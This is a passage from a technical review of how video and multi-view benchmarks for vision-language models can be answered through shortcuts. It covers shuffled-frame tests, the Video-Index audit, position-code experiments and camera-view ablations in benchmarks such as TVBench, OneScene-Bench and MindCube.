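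Neither gain means much for a model that can't do the task. VideoChat2, an older model, scored 35.0% on TVBench with the full video and 34.7% with shuffled frames. Its order gain is near zero because both scores are close to chance, so it can't be used to judge whether the questions require following time.

Shuffling the frames is also an imperfect way to remove order. A capable model can sometimes put them back in sequence, for example by placing a full plate before a half-eaten meal, which is itself temporal reasoning. A small gain from showing the frames in order may therefore mean either that the questions don't depend on order or that the order is easy to recover.

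### One well-chosen frame

Early single-frame baselines usually took a random or central frame, which might be blurred or miss the relevant moment. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built a stronger baseline called the atemporal probe, which learns to pick a good frame:

1. Sample a few frames at random and discard their order.
2. Turn the frames and the text into vectors with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP itself stays unchanged throughout.
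3. Let a small network, which has no information about where the frames came from in the video, choose one frame's vector.
4. Pick the answer whose vector is most similar to it.

The probe learns only which frame to choose, so its answers can use only what CLIP detects in a single frame. On MSR-VTT-MC, where a model picks the right caption for a clip from five, it scored 93.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best earlier video model and 84.8% for a single frame without the learned choice. On How2QA, a set of questions about instructional videos, it scored 65.1%, compared with 60.9% for the best video model in the comparison. Many of How2QA's counting questions needed only one frame that showed enough of the objects, although designers often include such questions to make a model keep track of objects through a clip.

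NExT-QA was a harder case because its designers wrote it to test causes and sequences. The probe still scored 49.2%, close to the 49.7% scored by HGA, a model that processes the whole video. On questions about causes, the probe scored 48.3% and HGA scored 46.3%. Buch and colleagues used the confidence and agreement of several probes to select the questions that could not be answered from a single frame. On this subset, the probe fell to 20.2%, which is chance level, while HGA scored 44.1%. Some of the probe's drop was expected because probes selected the questions, but HGA's score shows that the questions are still answerable.

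Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, trained a model on one random frame of each video, so it could not learn how one frame leads to the next. When answering questions, it received 12 frames together. It still matched or beat most models that had trained on many frames. On ActivityNet-QA, it scored 43.1%, against 41.4% for the best earlier model in their comparison. They attribute this to a "static appearance bias" in the datasets, meaning that models can do well by recognising objects and scenes. The result is evidence that answering the questions hardly requires information about order or motion, but it does not show whether a single frame would be enough.

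Lei and colleagues also proposed two search tasks with less of this bias. In one, the model has to find a video from a description that leaves out the object, such as "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it".

### How TVBench blocks both shortcuts

Cores and colleagues designed TVBench to avoid the faults they had found in MVBench. ChatGPT helped write the items for 11 of MVBench's 20 tasks, and its wording often revealed the answer. One question asks what entertaining thing a dog did, and only one of the options mentions a dog. In the action-counting task, "3" was the right answer to 90 of the 200 questions. A model could answer many of the remaining items from any single frame.

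TVBench has 2,654 items in ten tasks, made by filling short templates from existing annotations. The wrong options describe things that also happen in the clip. If a scene changes from a kitchen to a hallway, the options are "from the kitchen to the hallway" and the reverse, so a single frame of either room fits both. When a clip shows a funny event, the question asks whether it comes at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, rather than asking for a description of it. Several tasks use the same options for every question, and each option is correct equally often.

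On TVBench, the best text-only model scored 34.7%, the best model with one frame scored 36.3%, and people scored 94.8%. But some shortcuts remain that these averages don't show. On the task about the order of two actions, where chance is 50%, GPT-4o scored 62.1% from one frame and 59.3% from the video.

Playing the clips backwards gave the best evidence that a model follows motion. Tarsier-34B's accuracy at naming the direction in which an object moves fell from 48.3% to 4.3%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model apparently named the direction shown in the reversed clips, which is wrong under the original answer key.

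### The Video-Index audit

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied tests of this kind to 115 video benchmarks, all multiple-choice, in English and answerable without sound. They sampled 300 questions from each benchmark, or used all of them if there were fewer. They then ran "attackers", which are models or simple programs that receive only part of the material. Each attack belongs to one of five levels and counts at that level and every later one.

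| Level | What the attackers receive | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|---|
| Option | The answer options | 17 |
| Text | The question and the options | 13 |
| Pool | Other items of the benchmark with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Survived every level | | 38 |

The exploitability of a benchmark at level ℓ is the largest margin over chance that any attacker has reached by then:

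*ε*<sub>ℓ</sub> = highest attacker accuracy up to level ℓ − *c*

Here *c* is the chance level. The benchmark breaks at the first level where

*ε*<sub>ℓ</sub> ≥ *s*\* − *c* − *δ*

*s*\* is the accuracy of a reference model that receives the video, and *δ* is a tolerance of five percentage points. The chance level appears on both sides and cancels, so a benchmark breaks when the best attacker's accuracy comes within five points of the reference model's. The reference model is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames, or with 128 on long-video benchmarks where it scored near chance with 32.

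ExAct breaks at the first level. Its task is to choose the expert comment that fits a video of someone performing a skill. Claude Opus 5 saw only the five options and chose correctly on 240 of 300 items (80%), while the reference model scored 69% with the video. Chance is 20%, so exploitability is 80 − 20 = 60 points, above the 69 − 20 − 5 = 44 needed for a break. In one item, the correct option is the only one that uses "participant" instead of "player" and the only one that gives no reason for its advice.

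In total, attackers broke 35 benchmarks without visual input. At the pool level, one attacker copies the answer to the most similar earlier question, one gives a language model the eight most similar questions with their answers, and one trains a small classifier, much as the Test-set Stress-Test does. Copying works on TimeScope because the benchmark repeats the same question, options and answer for two videos of different lengths. Near-duplicate questions make up at least half the items in 63 of the 115 benchmarks.

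Captions caused most of the breaks at the frame level. Of the 78 benchmarks with complete results at that level, captions came within five points of the reference on 23, and one frame did so on 8. A separate model wrote each caption from one frame without seeing the question. For a NExT-QA question about why a blade stopped moving, the captions mentioned a man and a drone but none of the people in the wrong options, which was enough to answer it. Captions of 32 frames still cover the whole clip and can describe a change from one moment to the next, so a benchmark that breaks on captions may still require a model to follow events.

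A model can also score lower with one frame than with none. In the audit, scores on VSI-Bench were 36% without the video, 17% with one frame and 61% with 32 frames. A model that sees only one corner of a room may decline to guess. The 44-point gain from one frame to 32 therefore overstates the video's contribution, which is about 25 points over the score without video.

Of the 53 benchmarks that reached the order level, 51 had results for both of its tests. The model kept a median of 96% of its full-video accuracy when the video was shuffled, and 78% when it was given only a tenth of the video. Most of these benchmarks depend little on order, even though they had resisted every earlier attack.

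The percentages don't account for chance, so they make some losses look smaller than they are. Vinoground, a two-option benchmark of temporal order, kept 66% of its accuracy, but that was a fall from 82% to about 54%. Guessing earns 50%, so shuffling removed nearly all of the evidence of skill. TVBench kept 48% of its accuracy, which left it at about chance level, so its questions still depend on frame order after two years of stronger models. The caption attacker came closer to the reference model on TVBench, scoring 56% against 63%.

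### What a verdict depends on

Survival means only that these attackers failed, and Song and colleagues describe their exploitability figures as lower bounds.

The reference model matters as much as the attackers. If it scores near chance with the video, the benchmark breaks at the first level measured because guessing scores almost as well, even if nobody has found a shortcut. On HourVideo, a benchmark of very long videos, the reference scored 21% where chance is 20%. Such a benchmark may be too hard for the reference. With Claude Opus 5 as the reference, 48 benchmarks survive instead of 38. The tolerance has a larger effect, since 45 benchmarks survive with a tolerance of three points and only 19 with a tolerance of eight.

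Some attacks are also irrelevant to a benchmark's stated purpose. Frame order doesn't have to matter on a benchmark about objects in a scene, and answering from prior knowledge is fair on a benchmark of expert knowledge. When Song and colleagues counted only the relevant attacks for each benchmark, the number of benchmarks that survived rose to 53. All 15 benchmarks that had broken at the order level were outside the temporal group. Of the 18 temporal benchmarks, ten survived and six broke on the answer options alone, so most of the failures in this group had nothing to do with time.

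Newer benchmarks tended to break earlier. Of the 26 released through 2024, five (19%) broke before any visual input, compared with 30 of the 89 (34%) from 2025 and 2026. The rise came from the text and pool levels, where 17 of the 18 breaks were on newer benchmarks. Song and colleagues suspect that the cause is the growing use of language models to write questions. That fits the faults in MVBench, but they did not test it in the audit, and the comparison rests on only five early breaks among the older benchmarks. Newer benchmarks still broke early more often in all of their recounts with other tolerances, with the other reference model and with matched attacks.

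Song and colleagues also screened individual items and released the 840 hardest as a benchmark called Video-Index. They used Qwen3-VL-8B for much of the screening, which largely explains why it scores only 1.4% blind. Claude Opus 5 scores 21.3% blind and 56.8% with the video but no tools, close to the 55.0% scored by human volunteers. They also used Claude Opus 5 to check the answer key during selection, which may have favoured items that it interprets correctly.

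### Questions that need frames but not order

A single verdict on a benchmark can hide large differences between its questions. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) calculated both gains for each type of question in TempCompass, a benchmark of short videos. The table shows the results in percentage points for two families of open models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL.

| Question type | Multi-frame gain: Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL | Order gain: Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL |
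|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute, such as colour | 46 / 52 | 37 / 37 |
| Order of events | 29 / 21 | 33 / 30 |
| Direction | 17 / 19 | 14 / 12 |
| Speed | 11 / 11 | 5 / 1 |
| Action | 9 / 5 | 1 / 1 |
| All questions | 22 / 21 | 17 / 15 |

Models need several frames to answer questions about speed, but the order of the frames hardly matters. This makes sense if a model judges speed from how much the frames differ, since those differences remain after shuffling. Questions about actions depend little on having several frames or on their order. The models answered about half of these questions correctly without any images, compared with 29% expected by chance.

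In the row for the order of events, the order gain is larger than the multi-frame gain, which means that a single frame was more useful than shuffled frames. Shuffled frames should normally be at least as useful, but Rahman's single frame was the first of the clip, which shows which event came first. Designers who measure multi-frame gain on such questions should use a frame from the middle, as Rahman did in a follow-up check.

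TempCompass is one of the six temporal benchmarks that failed the Video-Index audit because of their answer options. Yet shuffling the frames lowered the scores of Rahman's models by 37 points on its questions about changing attributes. The two results are compatible because the audit assesses the benchmark as a whole, and the audit's reference model scored only 42% on it, losing more than ten points to faulty labels. A designer who discarded TempCompass because of the audit would lose some of the better questions about time.

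### Reversed frames with forward position codes

On TempCompass, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL have similar scores and similar gains. Rahman found that they nevertheless get the order of events from different places.

A vision-language model splits each video frame into patches and gives each patch a code for its position in the sequence. Normally these codes match the order in which the frames arrive. Rahman fed the frames in reverse but kept each frame's original codes. The model's answer should then describe the event as it originally happened if the model gets the order from the codes, or in reverse if it gets the order from the frames' arrival.

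Yumeng Shi and colleagues had introduced this manipulation in 2025, but they measured only how much it reduced support for the original answer. A drop in support could mean either that the model answered from the reversed frames or that the conflict disrupted its answer. Rahman therefore scored every answer against two keys, one for the original event and one for its reverse. This works when reversal changes the answer predictably, as when leftward motion becomes rightward. The table shows how often each model gave each answer on TVBench's 232 questions about direction of motion, where chance is 25%.

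| | Frames and codes both reversed: reversed event (%) | Only frames reversed: reversed event (%) | Only frames reversed: original event (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63 | 61 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79 | 65 | 5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 65 | 5 | 62 |
| Molmo2-8B | 60 | 8 | 67 |

The Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 families can both describe a backwards video when the frames and codes agree. When the frames and codes conflict, Qwen3-VL's answers match the frames and Molmo2's match the codes. Molmo2 receives the same backwards frames in both conditions, and changing only the codes reverses its answer.

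The opposite change, reversing the codes but keeping the frames in their normal order, gave a matching result. Molmo2's accuracy on TempCompass questions about changing attributes fell from about 97% to between 31% and 46%, while Qwen3-VL's fell only from about 96% to 88%.

Rahman also considered whether the models expect events to run forwards. On reversed clips, six of the seven models tested did tend to answer as if they were running forwards. Shown a reversed construction video, in which a building comes apart, they said that it was "being constructed". But this tendency is about equally strong in both families, so it can't explain why the families differ.

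When Rahman shuffled Molmo2's position codes and left the frames in order, accuracy fell nearly as much as when the frames were shuffled. Shuffling the codes lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. Putting the frames and codes in conflict shows which source of order a model relies on, which the order gain could not have revealed. Withholding or shuffling inputs is useful for finding out what a question requires.

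It is debatable whether relying on the codes is a shortcut, since they are correct in ordinary use. In Molmo2, the patches of each frame can draw on those of every other frame, earlier or later, so the codes are a large part of how the model represents order. In Qwen3-VL, a frame can draw only on frames that arrived before it, which gives the model another source of information about order. That difference may contribute to the result, but PerceptionLM, a third family, has the same restriction as Qwen3-VL and its result falls between the other two. The experiment supports the claim that two models with equal scores may fail in different situations better than it supports the claim that either lacks temporal understanding.

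The method also requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems, and all the models tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Reversed frames with forward codes are an artificial input, so the results don't predict how often either model fails on normal video.

### When following time is the confound

Benchmarks of spatial reasoning can have the opposite problem. The layout of a room doesn't change during a clip, but a model shown the room on video must remember earlier views and keep track of the camera. It also misses anything that appears only between the sampled frames.

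One Video-Index item combines these demands. The video follows someone through a furniture shop for about five minutes, and the question asks how many price tags the person has touched since closing a nightstand drawer. The answer is four, and no system that Song and colleagues tested got it right. A wrong answer could mean that the model missed a frame, didn't recognise a touch or lost track of when the drawer closed.

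The number of frames a model receives can alone change its score considerably. Claude Opus 5 scored 57% on LVBench, a long-video benchmark, with 32 frames and 75% with up to 600. Among 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes, scores rose by five points or more on 18 when the model received extra frames, and were still rising on nine at 600 frames. An evaluator who used only 32 frames would blame the model's reasoning for some errors caused by missing frames.

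The audit's results for VSI-Bench suggest that keeping track of the camera also matters. Shuffling the frames cut accuracy from 61% to about 33%, where chance is 29%. Shuffling should spoil the questions about when objects appear, but it doesn't change where the furniture is. The model presumably needs the camera's path to connect one view with the next. AI judges that reviewed the model's errors on the ordered video attributed 58% of them to spatial relations and scale, so tracking may be necessary even if tracking failures don't cause most of the errors.

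The simplest way to reduce this load is to replace the video with a few still views that contain all the evidence. The model then has no frames to miss and less to remember. If the designer asks the same questions in both forms, any improvement with stills estimates how much the video format lowered the model's score. Stills can also be sharper. When Song and colleagues varied resolution and frame rate separately for Qwen3-VL-8B, scores improved more with higher resolution on 11 benchmarks and more with additional frames on three, with little difference on the rest. Still views don't make a spatial task easy, as BedBench shows, and they introduce other shortcuts.

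Some spatial skills do require motion, and a benchmark designer can then separate camera motion from object motion. If a car drifts left in the picture, the car may have moved or the camera may have turned right. DSI-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of moving scenes, uses questions that distinguish the two. A model that describes the camera's motion correctly but gets the car's wrong has a narrower problem than a model that fails at both.

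Separating the two motions does not protect the questions from language cues. In the Video-Index audit, a model without the video scored 52% on DSI-Bench, where chance is 25%, and the reference scored 53% with 32 frames. Those scores are close enough to count as a break before any visual input. But the audit also recorded 70% with 8 frames and 74% with 128, so the 32-frame result looks like an anomaly. Against 74%, the blind score would still indicate a sizeable language shortcut but would not count as a break.

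## Multi-view questions that can be answered from one view

A model given several photographs of a room may be able to answer a question without combining them. It may find the whole answer in one photograph, or it may count the objects in each photograph separately and apply a simple rule to the totals. Benchmarks of cross-view integration claim to measure the harder skill of combining evidence from several viewpoints, which includes recognising the same object in each. Their questions should therefore not be answerable in either of these ways.

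### Five chairs in two views

Suppose one view of a room shows chairs 1, 2 and 3, another shows chairs 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the question is how many different chairs appear in total.

| Method | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Take the larger count | max(3, 4) | 4 |
| Add the counts | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| Match the chairs and count each one once | 3 + 4 − 2 | 5 |

If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sets of chairs in the two views, the correct total is

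|*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂| = |*S*₁| + |*S*₂| − |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂|.

A model can find the sizes of *S*₁ and *S*₂ from each view on its own, but these counts, 3 and 4, are consistent with any total from 4 to 7. To find the size of the overlap, it has to recognise chairs 2 and 3 from another angle.

Now suppose the second view shows only chairs 2 and 3. The correct total is 3, which is also the larger of the two views' counts, so a model that never compares the views can still get it right.

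Models sometimes add up counts from different views when they should check whether the views show the same objects. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026) describes a test in which five copies of a model each described one aerial photograph. Another copy, which saw only the descriptions, had to say how many tennis courts there were. The descriptions mentioned one blue court, one red court and two green ones, so it answered four. There were only two courts, but their reported colour varied with the viewpoint. One photograph showed both, so taking the largest count in any one description would have given the right answer. The same copy correctly worked out that a church with a steeple, one with a green spire and one with a teal spire were the same church.

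### Overlap in OneScene-Bench

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) is built around this distinction. It has 1,300 items, each with two photographs of the same real place, and 700 of the items are counting questions. Annotators checked which objects appear in both photographs and sorted the counting items by overlap. The table gives the range of accuracy across twelve models.

| Overlap | What the views show | Does the larger count work? | Items | Accuracy (%) |
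|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | The same objects | Yes | 200 | 45.5–81.5 |
| Subset | All the objects in one view, some of them in the other | Yes | 300 | 26.7–76.7 |
| Complementary | At least one object in each view that the other lacks | No | 200 | 4.5–50.0 |

With complementary views, the total is always higher than either view's count, so a model that counts each view correctly will always be wrong if it answers with the larger count. Adding the counts works only if the views share no objects. The definition allows such pairs, but a model would still have to know that no object appears in both views.

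Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most accurate model at every level of overlap, but its accuracy fell from 81.5% on complete overlap to 50.0% on complementary views. The accuracy of InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, fell from 72.0% to 14.5%. Reasoning at length before answering didn't help much. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 26.5% on complementary views, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary version.

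Suhas and colleagues tested whether models were simply reporting the larger single-view count or adding the two counts. They had four models count each view separately, then compared these counts with the models' answers for both views together. On complementary items, LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B's joint answer matched its larger single-view count 62.0% of the time and the sum of its counts 4.5% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 39.0% and 18.0%, so at least 43% of its answers matched neither rule. Matching the larger count is weak evidence that a model used that rule, because a model that compared the views but missed the one extra object would give the same number.

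Another experiment suggests that the extra images do affect models' answers. The researchers added up to four more photographs to the complete-overlap items. Every photograph showed all the objects, so a model could have answered from any one of them. Accuracy rose at first, but for all four models tested it peaked before the sixth view and then fell.

### Whether complementary items are harder anyway

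The drop on complementary views is not good evidence of poor integration, because those items are also harder in other ways. Without the photographs, four models scored between 34.0% and 41.0% on complete overlap but between 1.5% and 13.5% on complementary views. Complementary totals are probably larger and more varied, which makes them harder to guess and may also make them harder to count.

To allow roughly for guessing, the correction from the first section can be applied with blind accuracy in place of the chance level: (accuracy − blind accuracy) ÷ (1 − blind accuracy). This assumes that when a model sees the images but cannot count the objects, it guesses as well as it does without the images. Each cell below gives accuracy, blind accuracy and the corrected score, in per cent.

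| | Complete | Subset | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0 / 37.5 / 52 | 70.7 / 26.7 / 60 | 34.0 / 7.0 / 29 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.0 / 34.0 / 41 | 63.3 / 28.3 / 49 | 35.0 / 13.5 / 25 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.0 / 41.0 / 53 | 57.3 / 14.3 / 50 | 14.5 / 1.5 / 13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 55.5 / 40.0 / 26 | 53.0 / 17.7 / 43 | 18.0 / 3.5 / 15 |

Guessing accounts for much of the drop in scores from complete overlap to complementary views. Correcting for it shrinks LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B's drop from 37.5 points to 11. But guessing accounts for little of the drop from subset overlap to complementary views, which is still 24 to 37 points after the correction. This second comparison is therefore better evidence that models have trouble matching objects across views.

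The items may still differ in the number of objects, their size or how much of each is hidden. A stricter comparison would use only the items on which a model counts the objects correctly in each view alone. If the model still gave the wrong total, the error would almost certainly come from combining the views. Suhas and colleagues could make this comparison with their existing data, because they collected the models' single-view counts and annotators verified the correct counts. The study has no human scores, which would show whether people also find complementary items harder.

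### Edits in shared and unshared regions

OneScene-Bench also has 300 items that test integration without counting. The task is to decide whether two photographs of the same scene are consistent. In each item, an image generator was used to add an object or a visual flaw to one of the photographs. In half of the items, the other photograph also shows the edited spot, so the two are inconsistent because the addition should be visible in both. In the other half, the edited spot is hidden from the other camera or outside its field of view, so the photographs are still consistent.

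Because every item contains an edit, the model must not only notice the edit but also work out whether the other camera could have seen that spot. The twelve models scored between 47.0% and 55.7%, where chance is 50%, and two of them answered "yes" every time.

These scores do not show whether models missed the edits or saw them and misjudged what the other camera could see. The instructions may also have lowered the scores. They told models to answer "no" for any clear inconsistency, "such as a missing object, extra object", without mentioning that an object might be out of view. A model that took this literally would answer "no" whenever it found an object in only one photograph, and would score 50% even if it noticed every edit. The experiment would be more informative with clearer instructions and a separate question about whether the model noticed the edit.

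The same models did much better on questions about which of two objects was closer to a third. GPT-5.5 scored 92.7%, where chance is 50%. The designers favoured questions for which the two views provided complementary evidence, but they did not rule out questions that one view could answer. The high score is therefore weaker evidence that the model integrates the two views than a high score on complementary counting would be.

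### Taking views away in MV-RoboBench

For most multi-view questions, no simple formula guarantees that the question requires a second view. Researchers can instead remove all but one view and measure how far accuracy falls, a method they call single-view ablation.

*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a single-view ablation of MV-RoboBench, a set of 1,708 five-option questions about robot arms. Several cameras record each scene at once, including some on the grippers. The ablation kept only the view from the robot's head camera or from a fixed camera facing the scene.

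They tested four of the benchmark's eight tasks this way. They excluded the others because the questions would no longer make sense:

- Cross-view matching asks the model to find an object from one view in another.
- Viewpoint identification shows the head camera's image and asks which of five other images a gripper camera took at the same moment.
- Trajectory selection asks which of several coloured paths the gripper should follow, and some paths may be impossible to judge without the other views.
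- Affordance recognition asks which of five coloured lines marks the best place to grip an object. Each line appears in only one view, so removing a view removes some of the options.

The exclusions are reasonable, but they leave half of the benchmark's tasks without this check. A task may need several images without requiring a model to combine information across them. In affordance recognition, for example, a model could judge each grip from the one image that shows it and then pick the most promising one.

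The results for GPT-5 on the remaining tasks, where chance is about 20%, were as follows.

| Task | One view (%) | All views (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging distances | 36.3 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| Placing objects on a 3D grid | 78.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |
| Planning a sequence of movements | 77.0 | 79.4 | 2.5 |
| Choosing the next movement | 66.2 | 68.4 | 2.1 |

(The caption to the published ablation describes the lower figures as multi-view accuracy, but the benchmark's main results show that they are the single-view ones.)

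The ablation, which Feng and colleagues treat as confirmation that the tasks need several views, supports that conclusion only for judging distances. On the other three tasks, GPT-5 did almost as well with a single view, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can integrate views. GPT-4-turbo scored 41.7% on the planning questions from the text alone, about twice the chance level, so some of them may not need any view.

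Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 20.4% on distance questions whether it saw one view or all of them. Guessing would score about the same, so the identical scores do not show that one view is enough to answer these questions.

Even the 18.9-point gain does not prove that GPT-5 combined views. An added camera may have shown the answer more clearly than the head camera did, in which case the model only needed to pick the better picture. In a sample of its errors, GPT-5 often chose the option that looked most natural from the head camera even though the gripper cameras contradicted it. To rule out the use of one good view, an evaluator has to test every view on its own.

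### Sorting 10,007 questions with two models

Chaudhuri and Ghosh did test every view. They took 10,007 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MV-RoboBench, with between two and six views per question. They wanted to keep the ones that need several views, so they had a model sort them:

1. Shuffle the answer options, so that the position of the correct one gives nothing away.
2. Run the model without images. If its accuracy on a question is significantly above what its preference for certain option letters would produce, label the question blind-answerable.
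3. Run the model on each remaining question once per view, with that view in its usual place and plain grey images of the same size in place of the others.
4. If the best single-view result clears a threshold, label the question single-view-answerable.
5. Put everything else in a remaining group, which Chaudhuri and Ghosh call "genuinely synergistic".

Replacing the other views with grey images keeps the length and layout of the model's input the same. If the evaluator deleted those views instead, a change in accuracy could come from the shorter input rather than the missing evidence.

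The threshold guards against lucky guesses. If a model guesses independently on each view of a four-option question, it will be right at least once 82% of the time with six views (1 − 0.75⁶), compared with 44% with two. Because of these lucky guesses, the procedure would otherwise label most six-view questions as answerable from one view. Chaudhuri and Ghosh therefore set the threshold separately for each combination of task and number of views, at a fixed quantile of the results.

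They ran the whole procedure twice, with certifying models from different families.

| | Sorted by Qwen3-VL-32B | Sorted by InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-answerable | 3,086 (31%) | 3,029 (30%) |
| Single-view-answerable | 2,073 (21%) | 2,093 (21%) |
| Remaining | 4,848 (48%) | 4,885 (49%) |

The similarity of the totals is a poor measure of agreement between the two models. In both runs, the single-view group contains 30% of the questions that passed the blind test, which suggests that the quantile fixed its size in advance. The 21% is therefore not an estimate of how many questions can be answered from one view. The two models gave the same label to only 60.9% of the questions. Random labeling in the same proportions would produce about 37% agreement, so the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.38, where 1 is perfect.

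### How the certifying model changed a result

Chaudhuri and Ghosh wanted the sorted questions for an experiment on communication, with the same set-up as the tennis-court example. Several copies of a model each see one view and describe it in up to about 60 words, and another copy answers the question from their descriptions. They measured the gap as the accuracy of a single model that sees every view minus the group's accuracy.

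For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap on questions that were not blind-answerable was 10.0 points (38.7% against 28.7%) when Qwen3-VL-32B sorted the questions, but only 2.2 points (33.7% against 31.5%) when InternVL3.5-38B sorted them. Describing views in words therefore appears to lose a lot of information or very little, depending on which model sorts the questions.

Chaudhuri and Ghosh explain that the questions left after certification are those the certifying model cannot answer, so they are especially hard for similar models. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. By this explanation, InternVL3.5-8B should have a larger gap on the questions sorted by a related model, but its gaps were almost identical, at 3.6 points on those questions and 3.7 on the others.

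The two test sets also contained different questions, because the researchers split the material into training and test sets separately for each certifier. Before any blind-answerable questions were filtered out, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap was already 7.2 points on one test set and 3.2 on the other, which accounts for about half of the change from 10.0 to 2.2. Each filtered test set has fewer than 700 questions, so chance could also move each gap by a few points. A cleaner comparison would apply both sets of labels to the same test questions.

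When one model filters a benchmark, the results may depend on which model was used. Chaudhuri and Ghosh recommend certifying twice with unrelated models, and reporting both results takes little extra work once the labels exist. They also concede that whether a question counts as "synergistic" depends on the certifiers, and that a stronger model might answer some of the questions labeled synergistic from one view.

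Even with a second certifier, the remaining group may include questions that were missed because the objects are tiny, the question is confusing or the answer key is wrong. The group contains every question that the certifier failed to answer blind or from one view, and the procedure never requires the certifier to succeed with all the views. On the Qwen-sorted test set, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34.8% with every view on the remaining questions, compared with 47.8% on the single-view ones. Some of the difference may come from the need to combine views, and some from questions that are hard for other reasons. Questions that a capable model answers reliably with all the views but fails with each one alone would be stronger evidence that several views are needed.

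### Choosing camera positions in advance

Besides filtering finished questions, a designer can choose the camera positions so that each view lacks something the question needs. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, which does this with real photographs. MindCube has 21,154 questions about 976 groups of images and uses three camera arrangements.

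In the Rotation arrangement, the camera stays in one place and turns about 90 degrees between shots. Each photograph shows only what is straight ahead, and a question may ask what is to the left or behind.

In the Among arrangement, four cameras surround a central object and face it. Each photograph shows the central object in front of a different background object. The designers rejected a group of photographs if three or more had the same background, or if three or more had backgrounds so badly hidden that the other views could not fill in the missing parts.

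In the Around arrangement, the camera moves around a group of objects. Two objects that are side by side from the front may be one behind the other from the side, so the nearer one can hide the other. One possible question is whether a table is behind the bin when seen from the side.

These positions hide some information from the view that a question is about, but a model may still be able to answer without combining views. For Around, the designers required the front photograph to show all the relevant information clearly. A model can work out the side view from that photograph alone if it knows where the side camera stood, and the example questions state that the images show the front, left and right. Such a question tests whether a model can imagine another viewpoint. This skill is useful but differs from cross-view integration.

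The wording of a question in Among can also reduce the need to compare views. One question says that the four viewpoints are front, left, back and right, and asks what is behind someone standing at the third viewpoint. The answer is the background object in the first photograph, because the front and back cameras face each other. A model can work this out from the labels and that one photograph, without recognising any object in two views. *VIEW2SPACE* (Ke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that MindCube often describes the relations between views in words.

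Wang and colleagues support their design with several tests, but none measures how well a model would do with one photograph. When they replaced the photographs with captions, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 47.1% to 34.2% with brief captions and 35.9% with detailed ones. Both are close to the 32.4% expected by chance, which shows that the images matter. Five people averaged 94.6% on a smaller version of the benchmark, so the questions are answerable. In the Around arrangement, accuracy fell steeply as the object in question became more hidden, and the models often guessed from what was nearby instead of using another view. These results suggest that models have trouble retrieving evidence from other views.

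VIEW2SPACE uses simulated scenes, which give the designers exact control over the cameras. The benchmark combines views from a drone, directly overhead, a person's eye level and a fixed surveillance camera. The software records each object's position and traces rays from points on the object's surface to each camera. The share of rays blocked by other objects measures how hidden the object is from that camera.

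Ke and colleagues say that no single view is enough to answer the questions. Their evidence is mostly that the benchmark is difficult. On its multiple-choice questions, most models scored only slightly above the 28.6% expected by chance, while GPT-5 scored 59.9% and people averaged 89.9%. But a question can be difficult and still need only one view, for example if the relevant object is small. When reading models' responses, Ke and colleagues also noticed that direct answers were sometimes correct because of shortcut cues.

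Their training experiment provides some indirect support. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 300,000 generated examples whose explanations mark the location of each relevant object. Its score on the small version of MindCube rose from 36.7% to 70.0%, although it had not trained on any MindCube questions. The two benchmarks use different images and question templates, so the model probably learned more than the wording of one benchmark. It may have become better at integrating views, but it may equally have become better at imagining a scene from another angle, which also helps on MindCube.

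For a more direct check, designers could use the simulator's records to flag every question whose relevant objects are all clearly visible from one camera, then test whether models and people can answer it from that view alone. For both VIEW2SPACE and MindCube, the most convincing evidence would come from people, who do well when they see every view. If volunteers who saw only the most useful view fell to chance level, that would show that the questions need more than one view.

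## Paired questions that differ in one fact

A designer can ask the same question about two images that differ in one fact, so that the correct answers differ. For example, one photograph shows a kitchen with the fridge open, another shows the same kitchen with the fridge closed, and the question for both is "Is the fridge open?" These two items form a minimal pair.

Knowing that fridges are usually closed doesn't help with such a pair. The text is the same both times, so a model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and gets one item right and one wrong. It scores 50% on single items, but 0% if the evaluator counts a pair only when both answers are right.

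| How the model answers | Single items right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image and repeats its answer | 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each item | 50 | 25 |
| Has the skill for half the pairs and repeats its answer on the rest | 75 | 50 |
| Has the skill for every pair but slips at random on a quarter of its answers | 75 | 56 |

A pair score well below 25% is a sign that a model often gives the same answer to both questions in a pair. But the last two models in the table have the same accuracy and similar pair scores, so pair scoring is much better for detecting a fixed answer than for distinguishing missing skill from carelessness.

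### Balanced clipart and balanced photographs

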